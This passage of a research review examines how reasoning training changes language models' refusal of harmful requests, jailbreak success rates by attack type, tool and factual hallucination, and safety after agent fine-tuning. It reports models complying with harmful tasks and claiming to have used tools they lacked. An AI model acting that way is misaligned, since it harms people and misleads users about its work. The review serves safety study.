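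The measurements also depend on which tokens Yong and Bach use to calculate the direction. Before the trace begins, that choice determines whether s1.1-7B appears to represent harmful requests as safe or unsafe. In the trace they measured with both sets of tokens, perceived harm fell at the justifications either way. Nearly all of this analysis concerns one seven-billion-parameter model, so other models may behave differently.

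### Where in the trace a model decides

An ordinary assistant must decide whether to refuse by the time it starts its answer, but a reasoning model can decide at any point in its trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for that point by making models repeat parts of their reasoning. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five traces per prompt, and sampled five answers from each trace.

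In all four models, answers that followed the same trace varied much less than answers that followed different traces. The two would have varied equally if refusal had been determined before the trace began, so the content of the trace affects whether the model refuses.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then chose 32 prompts for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace. They cut each trace after successive sentences and had the model complete it ten times from each point. With DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On one prompt, an opening sentence led to almost full compliance in 15 attempts, while another with nearly the same meaning led to a refusal every time.

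The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so both models may have learned to associate certain openings with refusal by imitating DeepSeek-R1. If so, some of what looks like deliberation in a distilled model is imitation of the teacher's style, and whether it refuses may depend on which opening it happens to write.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outcome formed more gradually over the trace. OpenAI trained this model to recall and reason about safety rules, which could explain the difference, but so could its larger size or the use of reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so the results provide little evidence about requests that a model always refuses or always answers.

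Yin and colleagues place the decisive moment at the end of the trace instead. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether it will refuse. In models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's refusal score rose early in the trace and stayed as high as in much safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the trace before the answer. The score dropped little or not at all in Qwen3-Thinking and Phi, which refused more reliably.

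Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced harmful compliance to below 10% in the poorly aligned models. This is good evidence that those heads affect refusal, and that a model can comply with harmful requests while still being able to refuse them.

The high score earlier in the trace is more ambiguous. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. A probe that only recognised dangerous topics would separate the two groups just as well. The high score may therefore mean that the model recognises the request as harmful, as s1.1 does in its traces, rather than that it intends to refuse.

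That reading would also help reconcile the two accounts, which both include DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B. The model's opening sentence could make compliance very likely while its activations continue to indicate a dangerous topic until the answer begins. Neither team tested this explanation.

### Attack prompts

Users may also disguise harmful requests instead of making them directly. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) compared three reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on 35 sets of attack prompts. Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the non-reasoning models. They counted an attack as successful only if the model fully complied, a much stricter standard than Yong and Bach's.

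One of the three pairs is Llama 3.3 70B and Nemotron Super, which NVIDIA made from it. The table gives the results for this pair and the averages over all three.

| Type of attack | Probes | Ordinary models | Reasoning models | Llama 3.3 70B | Nemotron Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| Overriding the model's instructions | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
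| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% | 75.1% | 70.6% |
| Unsafe code for web pages | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% | 50.0% | 1.1% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% | 33.7% | 42.3% |
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Text added to the end of a request | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| All | 35 | 45.5% | 42.5% | 58.6% | 53.5% |

The overall advantage of three points does not show that reasoning helps, because it depends on how many probes each category contains. If every category counted equally, attacks would succeed slightly more often against the reasoning models (45.1% versus 44.4%).

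The differences within categories are larger but inconsistent. The automated search succeeded 81.5% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% against DeepSeek-V3, but it succeeded less often against Nemotron Super than against Llama. These percentages are all multiples of 1/27, so there were probably only 27 attempts per model. The pairs are also loosely matched. For instance, Krishna and colleagues compared Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ with a Qwen model specialised for coding.

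Nemotron Super did better than its Llama parent in five of the seven categories. NVIDIA had included about 31,000 safety examples in the model's training, which may have helped, but the other changes could also be responsible. One of the three researchers, Galinkin, works at NVIDIA. The tests did not cover indirect prompt injection, because every attack came from the user.

The small gap between reasoning and ordinary models under attack is compatible with the large one that Yong and Bach found on direct requests. Their ordinary models refused almost every direct request, so refusal rates could drop a lot. The ordinary models in Krishna and colleagues' test already complied with nearly half of the attacks, which left less room for an increase. Similarly, an attack adds little when a model already complies with most direct requests. For example, s1.1-7B complied with 80% of them, and three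 kinds of disguise raised that only to between 85% and 92%.

### Factual answers after different kinds of training

Developers have reported conflicting effects of reasoning on hallucination. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better than its predecessor on SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, while OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that different training methods explained the conflicting results.

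They tested models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and on 17,944 easier ones from TriviaQA, without giving them any documents. They grouped the reasoning models by whether their developers had used SFT, reinforcement learning, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the pairs, with the ordinary model's score first.

| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
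|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT only | DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

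All four models that had SFT followed by reinforcement learning improved on both tests. Every model that had only one of the two got worse on at least one test. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either step alone increases it.

The evidence that the full sequence helps is thin. Of the four pairs Yao and colleagues tested, only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with the model its developer started from, and it gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the reasoning and ordinary modes of the same model, which measures the effect of switching modes rather than the effect of training. They compared R1 with the finished assistant DeepSeek-V3 because the pre-trained model R1 was built from was too expensive to run.

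Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of hallucination. It treats an abstention and an invented answer alike, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" might appear to hallucinate more. More abstention is unlikely to explain the distilled Llama 70B's drop in accuracy on SimpleQA, since AbstentionBench found that it abstained less than the model it was built from.

Some wrong answers result from broken reasoning. Yao and colleagues found that in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA, the trace repeated the same mistaken idea until it ran out of space, and in 4.3% the final answer contradicted the trace. Answering all of those questions correctly would have recovered only about 12 of the 20 points the model lost.

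Reasoning training can also make a model worse at judging its own certainty. Yao and colleagues asked a model each TriviaQA question ten times and measured its confidence as the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy widened for the three models they checked that had only one kind of training, for example from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B. It narrowed from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

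They report that information about uncertainty had also disappeared from the activations of models with one kind of training, but this result is doubtful. Nine of their probe's ten accuracy figures are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores. This could be a copying error, or the probe may have predicted that every answer was correct.

Kini and colleagues tested abstention more directly by asking about news from August to December 2025, after every tested model's training data ended. Ordinary assistants declined to answer 25% of these questions, compared with 17% for models trained by reinforcement learning and 8% for distilled models. Models trained by SFT on traces declined 77%, but they also declined most questions about events they could have known about. The distilled models declined the fewest questions about recent news, but they declined harmless moral questions far more often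 than the ordinary assistants did.

Yao and colleagues found that hallucination did not increase with the amount that training changed a model. On average, training changed the parameters of GLM-4-Z1-32B nearly 300 times as much as those of DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points.

Kini and colleagues instead measured how far the models' outputs had shifted from those of the models they were built from, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also appears in GRPO. They suggest that a large shift is a warning sign of worse behaviour, but the sign is unreliable. On prompts likely to draw offensive text, the outputs of a distilled model and one trained by reinforcement learning had shifted about equally far, but distilled models on average produced much less offensive text. Testing behaviour directly is therefore safer than inferring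 it from the size of the shift.

### Models with added safety training

Most of the reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests are small and were trained mainly to solve problems. But *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with between 3 and 235 billion parameters, and found that the three safest were all reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking.

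Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. A ranking of finished models cannot establish that, because the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on safety rules, first with examples of reasoning about them and then with rewards from a judge that took safety into account. That training could explain gpt-oss's rank just as well as reasoning could. Li and colleagues also warn that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety.

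The effect of distillation also seems to depend on the method. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with models from the Cogito family, which uses iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), built on the same base models. The comparison covers adversarial robustness, which is how well a model copes with inputs designed to make it fail. This is related to refusal but not the same. With Qwen2.5-14B, the robustness score fell sharply after R1 distillation but improved with IDA. With Llama 3.1 8B, R1 distillation reduced the score to almost zero, while IDA reduced it moderately.

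*aiXamine* attributes this to R1 distillation being off-policy, meaning the student imitates text written by another model. After R1 distillation, the student's activations bore almost no resemblance to the base model's, whereas Cogito's method largely preserved them. This supports NVIDIA's choice of on-policy distillation for Nemotron 3 Ultra, although *aiXamine* compares whole training recipes and does not isolate the effect of off-policy distillation.

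Distillation does not always leave a model with weak refusals. Qwen3-8B learned to reason by distillation, partly on-policy, from a larger Qwen model. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it refused more readily than DeepSeek's distilled models.

These results show that reasoning models need not comply with harmful requests at high rates, but they don't show whether the refusal gap has closed. Measuring the gap requires an otherwise similar model without the reasoning training, and OpenAI has not released one for gpt-oss. The nearest evidence is from Olmo 3, whose Think version complied with harmful requests 4 to 6 percentage points more often than its Instruct version. If that difference is typical, safety training leaves a much smaller gap than the one Yong and Bach found, but does not eliminate it.

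Comparing a model with its parent is less useful for NVIDIA's current models than for the Llama-Nemotron models, which NVIDIA built from assistants that Meta had already trained to refuse. The only earlier stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra available for comparison is NVIDIA's own pre-trained model. Nemotron 3 Ultra would probably refuse more than that model, but the difference would not show whether learning to reason had weakened its refusals.

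## Training experiments that change one thing at a time

When a finished reasoning model hallucinates more than an ordinary assistant, learning to reason is only one of many possible causes. Controlled training experiments can narrow down the causes.

### Requests that need a missing tool

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *The Reasoning Trap* to test whether learning to reason increases tool hallucination. (A different Yin worked on *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*.) They chose 296 tools, for tasks such as finding a restaurant's address, and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. In the no-tool test, the user asks for the tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Reviewers removed requests that a model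 could partly answer from memory, so the right response is always to say that the necessary tool is missing.

DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses. It counted a response as a hallucination if the model claimed to have the missing tool, used the irrelevant one, tried to write its own, or answered without a tool. In one example, a model claimed to have used an address tool and gave a restaurant's address in "Foodville, USA".

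### Tool training with and without reasoning

In the main experiment, Yin, Sha and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic tasks. In each task, the model had to combine the tools provided to reach a known answer. One copy had to write a reasoning trace before it called a tool, while the other called tools directly. Both copies had the same data, reward function and training settings.

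| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The copy trained to reason hallucinated on nine in ten of the no-tool requests and on every distractor request.

The model's general ability to follow instructions fell too little to explain this. Its score on IFEval, which tests exact instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a test of more complex instructions fell from 60.8 to 59.4. On BFCL Multi-Turn, a test of tool calling over several turns, its score rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that the training had gone well.

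Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step, not with reinforcement learning in general. But the two copies differ in how much they learned: the reward rose by 0.23 for the copy with reasoning and by 0.06 for the other. If hallucination had risen in proportion to the reward, the copy without reasoning would have reached about 49% on the no-tool test and 67% on the distractor test. Its actual rates were 41% and 64%, so most of the gap between the copies could reflect how well each had learned to use tools.

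Reasoning might still be the root cause, since it may have allowed one copy to learn more. Comparing the copies at checkpoints where they earned the same reward could separate the two explanations. Yin, Sha and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so this comparison should be possible.

### Beyond tool training

Yin, Sha and colleagues also trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Both hallucination rates rose as the model got better at mathematics, so overfitting to tool tasks cannot be the whole explanation. However, they didn't train a copy on mathematics without reasoning, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the reasoning or some other effect of the training was responsible.

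Their comparison of distilled models is weaker because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues pointed out, DeepSeek did not start from the Meta and Alibaba assistants used for comparison. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B hallucinated on 96.3% of the no-tool requests, compared with 62.5% for Meta's assistant. The distilled Qwen 7B hallucinated on 74.3%, compared with 34.8% for Alibaba's.

Switching reasoning on and off in one model avoids that problem. Qwen3-8B hallucinated on 12 of the 296 no-tool requests with reasoning off and on 16 with it on, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the distractor test, the number rose from 107 to 168, far too large an increase to be chance. For Qwen3-32B, the counts differed by only 11 on the no-tool test and 12 on the distractor test.

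The distractor result for Qwen3-8B suggests that writing a trace can itself lead a model to misuse a tool, without any change to its parameters. The test's prompt may have contributed to the errors. It explained how to call functions and present a final answer, but not what to do if no function suited the task. It also told models in reasoning mode to think first and then call a function.

In four pairs of released models, the reasoning version also hallucinated more than the ordinary assistant on both tests. The largest increase was for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 3.4% to 29.4% without a tool. The rate for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, rose from 1.0% to 4.4%. These rates are far below the 90.2% in the main experiment, which trained a small, older model on a single kind of task.

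### What changed inside the model

To look for a mechanism, Yin, Sha and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after the mathematics training. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\,\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

Here $K$ is a table of how similar the original model's activations are for each pair of prompts, and $L$ is the same table for the trained model. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the two tables agree. CKA is 1 when both models represent the same prompts as similar to one another, and 0 when the two tables are unrelated.

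CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. Yin, Sha and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the model's tool representations, and suggest that reasoning training damages abilities it does not exercise.

Results in the paper's appendix weaken this explanation. In the model trained with tools and reasoning, CKA fell about as much for tool requests as for mathematics, to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the first few layers. Yet this model hallucinated on 90.2% of the no-tool requests. Hallucination can therefore rise sharply without a large shift in the activations, and the shift after mathematics training may be a side effect.

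They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish correct responses from hallucinated ones by their activations. Its accuracy in the later layers was above 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore partly distinguish the two kinds of response, but this classifier is not reliable enough to detect hallucinations in practice.

### An instruction and a preference remedy

When Yin, Sha and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the model not to use tools it doesn't have, hallucination on the no-tool test fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

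Preference training with DPO worked better. It used pairs of responses to two kinds of request. When the tool was missing, the chosen response stated that it was missing and the rejected one contained an invented result. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it and the rejected one declined the request. These second pairs were meant to keep the model from learning to decline everything. The hallucination rate fell to 55.8% without a tool and 71.4% with a distractor, but the reward on tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

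After DPO, the model still hallucinated more than it had before any of this training, but it was also better at using tools. Across the original model, the two trained copies and the DPO version, both hallucination rates rise with reward. This is consistent with the model becoming more likely to use tools in general, whether or not a suitable one exists. Yin, Sha and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but they tried only one prompt and one form of preference training. Adding tasks with missing tools to the reinforcement learning might reduce the trade-off.

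### False statements in correct attempts

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) investigated another way reasoning training can produce hallucinations. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose a model is asked to name the world's highest mountain and writes in its trace that Mount Everest is in Arizona, but still answers correctly. Training then makes the false statement more likely along with the answer.

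They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of factual questions. For the first set, taken from TriviaQA, they started from the developers' finished models. The second set was about a collection of articles and stories, which they taught to pre-trained models before the reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1-mini checked correct attempts at training questions against the stories or web sources and extracted false statements. It then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question that included it as an option.

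The memorisation score for a false statement $h$ is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T - p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) - a(M_p, h)$$

Here $M_p$ is the last checkpoint before training reinforced the statement, $M_T$ is the final checkpoint, and $a(M_j, h)$ is 1 if checkpoint $j$ chooses the false statement and 0 otherwise. If the model did not choose the false statement beforehand but chose it at three of the four later checkpoints, the score is 0.75.

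Recall of the reinforced statements rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points across all six models and both sets of questions. For comparison, Atmakuru and Goyal extracted false statements from the models' attempts at questions left out of training, and recall of these rose by only 0.17 points. The gap appeared in every model and for both sets of questions.

This comparison controls for general changes in the model during training, but the model trained on the questions for only one of the two groups of statements, so the groups differ in more than reinforcement. False statements from wrong attempts at the same training questions would be a closer control.

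The model still learned false statements that it retracted later in its trace. On TriviaQA, the memorisation scores for retracted statements were within 0.18 points of the scores for statements it did not retract. This is expected with GRPO, which gives the retracted statement and the retraction the same advantage. Retracting a mistake is useful in mathematics, but here the mistake remained in the text that training reinforced.

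The effect was generally stronger for difficult questions. This may be because GRPO gives a correct attempt a larger advantage when few others succeed, and any false statement in that attempt is reinforced as strongly as the rest of it.

Atmakuru and Goyal also let the models abstain by replacing one option with "None of the above", which was then the correct answer. After training reinforced a false statement, the models chose it 7.23 points less often on average. Another pass through the training data did not generally erase the false statements. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the average memorisation score by only about half a point.

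These effects are modest, and choosing a false statement from a list doesn't mean that a model would produce it unprompted in conversation. But Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the probability the models assigned to the false statements rose sharply after reinforcement, a measure closer to ordinary use. The models acquired some false beliefs even though the training improved their accuracy on new questions.

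They say their recipe broadly resembles those of commercial developers, and cite Nemotron 3 Nano as an example. The distillation in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* could weaken the effect, because a teacher that assigned a low probability to a false statement would make the student less likely to write it, even within a correct attempt. But a teacher trained with GRPO could itself have memorised false statements.

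### Whether one missing reward explains the results

Models trained on mathematics usually get no reward for saying that they don't know. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that this omission connects several findings about unreliable reasoning models. On this account, a model trained on GSM8K learns mathematics but also learns to always produce an answer, even when it should say that a tool is missing.

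Ravikumar combines *The Reasoning Trap* with two other results. Suleymanov and colleagues studied how models rewrite text that software has flagged as sensitive. Bastounis and colleagues proved that a system that answers consistently however someone phrases a question must give infinitely many wrong answers on some problems, unless it can say "I don't know". Ravikumar concedes that the failures have different sources and claims only that they call for the same remedy, which is to decline when an answer is too likely to be wrong. Current models do not meet the theorem's conditions, and rewriting sensitive text is not hallucination, so neither result helps much in explaining why reasoning training makes models invent things.

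*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) provides more direct support. The paper reports that ordinary reinforcement learning could reduce how often models declined unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models recovered much of their tendency to decline them, with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems. NVIDIA's abstention teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra also shows that rewarding abstention can increase it. The guessing threshold gives a reason to expect both results.

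But the lack of a reward for abstaining cannot fully explain the hallucinations. The two copies in *The Reasoning Trap* were trained with the same reward function and on tasks that always had suitable tools, so neither could be rewarded for declining. Yet one hallucinated on 41% of the no-tool requests and the other on 90%. The missing reward may have allowed both rates to rise, but something else must explain the difference. Qwen3-8B's two modes also share a training history, although that training could have affected them differently.

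Giving abstentions a partial reward would not stop training from reinforcing the memorised false statements, because a correct attempt containing one would still earn the full reward. Preventing this would require a reward that also checks the trace. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that such a check would take a lot of compute for long traces, and that penalising every false statement might discourage the exploration that makes reasoning useful.

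Ravikumar says the argument would be refuted if a method fixed all the failures without any mechanism for abstaining. This test would be hard to apply because declining is the only right response to a request for a missing tool, so any successful method would make the model abstain more. A better test would be to train copies of a model that differ only in whether declining earns a reward, then test each one on tool hallucination, unanswerable questions and memorised statements.

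Ravikumar proposes changing the benchmarks developers use to compare models, since most of them also give no credit for abstaining. The scoring rule affects rankings on SimpleQA, where published results place GPT-4o second of eight models by accuracy, but sixth if each wrong answer cancels a right one. Ravikumar acknowledges that developers have already improved abstention through post-training without such a change, and calls better benchmarks necessary but not sufficient.

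### Harmless agent training and harmful tasks

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless examples can make a chat model more willing to help with harmful requests, though the effect is smaller than with harmful examples. Plaut (2026) recounts this finding in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*.

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same happens when a model learns to act as an agent. They used SFT to train three open models on harmless examples of navigating the web or completing tasks by writing code. They also trained two closed models on the code examples. Before and after training, they gave each model harmless and harmful tasks. The 63 harmful web tasks came from their own benchmark. The table shows each percentage before and after training.

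| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
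| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but Qwen and GLM became more capable of causing harm on the web without refusing less. Qwen refused two of the 63 harmful web tasks before training and eight afterwards, while the number it completed rose from nine to 36. Before training, it had neither refused nor completed most of the tasks, probably because it was bad at using websites. GLM shows the same pattern, with one more refusal after training.

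Llama refused 20 of the harmful web tasks before training and five afterwards. On code tasks, all five models refused less often after training, though the decline for GPT-4o mini was small.

The exact figures are uncertain because a later table gives different ones. In that table, the same fine-tuned Llama completes 76.2% of the harmful web tasks, not 61.9%, and refuses none. It also succeeds on 84.3% of the harmless code tasks, so the apparent lack of improvement on them may be an error. The results on harmful tasks change in the same direction in both tables.

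Several models had low refusal rates even before the agent training, perhaps partly because refusal in chat does not carry over well to actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on the same harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests that models refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to unsafe tool calls once tools were available. This happened without any further training, so a developer who tests only chat responses may overestimate how safe the agent is even before agent training.

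Hahm and colleagues also found that the trained models could still refuse. When they forced Llama's replies to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then used an automatic search to find better opening phrases, which raised refusal of harmful web tasks by an average of 68 points across the three open models and reduced success on harmless ones by about 2. Chat refusals usually begin with a recognisable phrase, which agent training seems to have replaced with the start of an action.

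Hahm and colleagues did not train a matching copy on harmless data unrelated to agents, so it is unclear whether learning to use tools weakens refusal more than other training does. They cite earlier work by Lyu and colleagues, who found that models became more harmful after training on mathematics and medical knowledge, so the effect may not be specific to agents.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares agents trained on different kinds of data, including ToolACE, a public set of tool-calling examples. All the trained versions got worse by similar amounts on general tests, such as those for toxicity and truthfulness, but they differed in how often they took harmful actions as agents. Among versions whose training data did not come from prompts for harmful behaviour, that rate depended on which model generated the data. This matters for recipes like NVIDIA's, which use examples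 from many models, although these tests do not measure refusal.

### When later training preserves caution

Plaut found more persistence than the earlier work suggests. He used 144 simulated tool tasks, most of them legitimate requests that could go wrong, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. A judge scored each agent separately for safety and helpfulness. The four open models he started from scored poorly on safety because they usually acted before gathering the information they needed.

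Plaut trained these models with DPO to be safer, then trained them again to be more helpful. He measured how much of the improvement in safety remained:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{help}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $S_{\text{help}}$ after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{both}}$ after safety training followed by helpfulness training. On average, 84% of the improvement remained. If safety training alone gave a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.0, a model trained on both would score about 2.3.

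This does not contradict Hahm and colleagues' results, because the two experiments used different safety training. Plaut taught caution on the same kind of tool task as the helpfulness training, and DPO penalised drift from the safer model. Hahm and colleagues relied on the developers' existing safety training, much of it probably in chat, and then trained the models to imitate successful agents. The effects of safety training may last longer if it uses the kind of task that the model will be given later.

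In all of Plaut's training runs, however, safer models were less helpful, even when he rewarded safety and helpfulness together. His training data contained examples that scored well on both, such as ones that gathered information and then offered the user clear options.

### Refusal after imitation and after reinforcement learning

The training method may matter as well as the data. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training on five sets of harmful prompts. On average across the comparisons, the share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points after SFT on reasoning examples and fell by about 3 after RLVR on mathematics or code.

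Their 32-billion-parameter models allow a closer comparison, because all three reasoning models come from the same assistant. The table shows the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails, the largest set of prompts, and on a smaller set.

| Model | BeaverTails (1,000 prompts) | Q-Harm (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 10% |
| After RLVR | 15.7% | 12% |
| OpenThinker, after SFT | 27.5% | 33% |
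| s1.1, after SFT | 50.3% | 45% |

RLVR did much less damage than SFT, but it still raised the number of harmful answers on BeaverTails from 99 to 157, which is unlikely to be chance. The overall average hides this increase partly because it includes two models built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model gave harmful answers to 63% of the BeaverTails prompts before RLVR, which lowered the rate to 53% in one model and 38% in the other.

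Cho and colleagues also argue mathematically that RLVR preserves safety. They show that the optimal model is exactly as safe as the starting model if the kinds of response that succeed on the training tasks are as likely to be safe as other responses. But this assumes much of what the experiment needs to establish. The assumption fails if persistence helps a model solve mathematics problems and also makes it less likely to refuse.

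The comparison changes the training data as well as the method. Cho and colleagues trained the RLVR model on mathematics problems, whereas other teams had trained OpenThinker and s1.1 on their own collections of long reasoning traces. Isolating the effect of the method would require applying SFT and RLVR to the same problems. The result is still consistent with the high compliance with harmful requests that Yong and Bach found in the smaller s1.1-7B.

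Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. Its rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose only from 14.3% to 17.1%, which could be due to chance. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues gave the same model similar training and found a consistent rise in tool hallucination. A developer who checked only refusal after such training could therefore miss that the model invents tools more often.

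## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

Anyone who downloads a model with a reasoning switch can run the same prompts in both modes without training anything. With reasoning on, most of the Qwen3 models compared this way comply with harmful requests slightly more often. Reasoning makes some models more vulnerable to prompt injection and others less. The evidence on abstention is more limited and shows no clear effect.

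### What the switch can isolate

Most of these comparisons use Alibaba's Qwen3 models. When a user turns reasoning off, the chat template starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model answers directly after it (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). The parameters stay the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from the reasoning trace or from another setting that changed with the switch.

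The invented harmful compliance rates below illustrate what this comparison leaves out.

| | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 5% | 7% |
| After reasoning training | 35% | 40% |

A tester using the switch measures only the bottom row, where writing a trace adds 5 points. The training did far more damage, raising the rate without a trace from 5% to 35%, but the switch can't show this because both modes share that damage. Comparing the finished model with the original assistant (40% against 5%) would show the whole increase, but not how much came from writing a trace. To measure the 7%, a tester would ask the original assistant to reason step by step before answering.

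The effect of a reasoning trace can also depend on how the model was trained. Llama-Nemotron's safety examples probably contained no traces. If this makes the model refuse differently with reasoning on than with it off, different training data might remove the difference. Each result therefore applies to one trained model, not to reasoning in general.

Switching reasoning off doesn't always stop it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning one model on examples of both modes, and the modes can blend. In one example from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B left its reasoning block empty on a competition mathematics problem but then wrote phrases such as "wait" in its visible answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode as "a softened form of thinking". If some reasoning continues in the off mode, comparing the two modes will understate the effect of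 reasoning.

### Refusal in Qwen3

Latif and colleagues, who also tested the Olmo 3 checkpoints, gave harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) did the same for three sizes, using 2,000 harmful queries from the WildJailbreak collection and a different judge model. The table shows the share of final answers that the judge models considered harmful.

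| Model | Source | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Latif and colleagues | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Latif and colleagues | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Latif and colleagues | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Latif and colleagues | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 35.4% | 41.4% |
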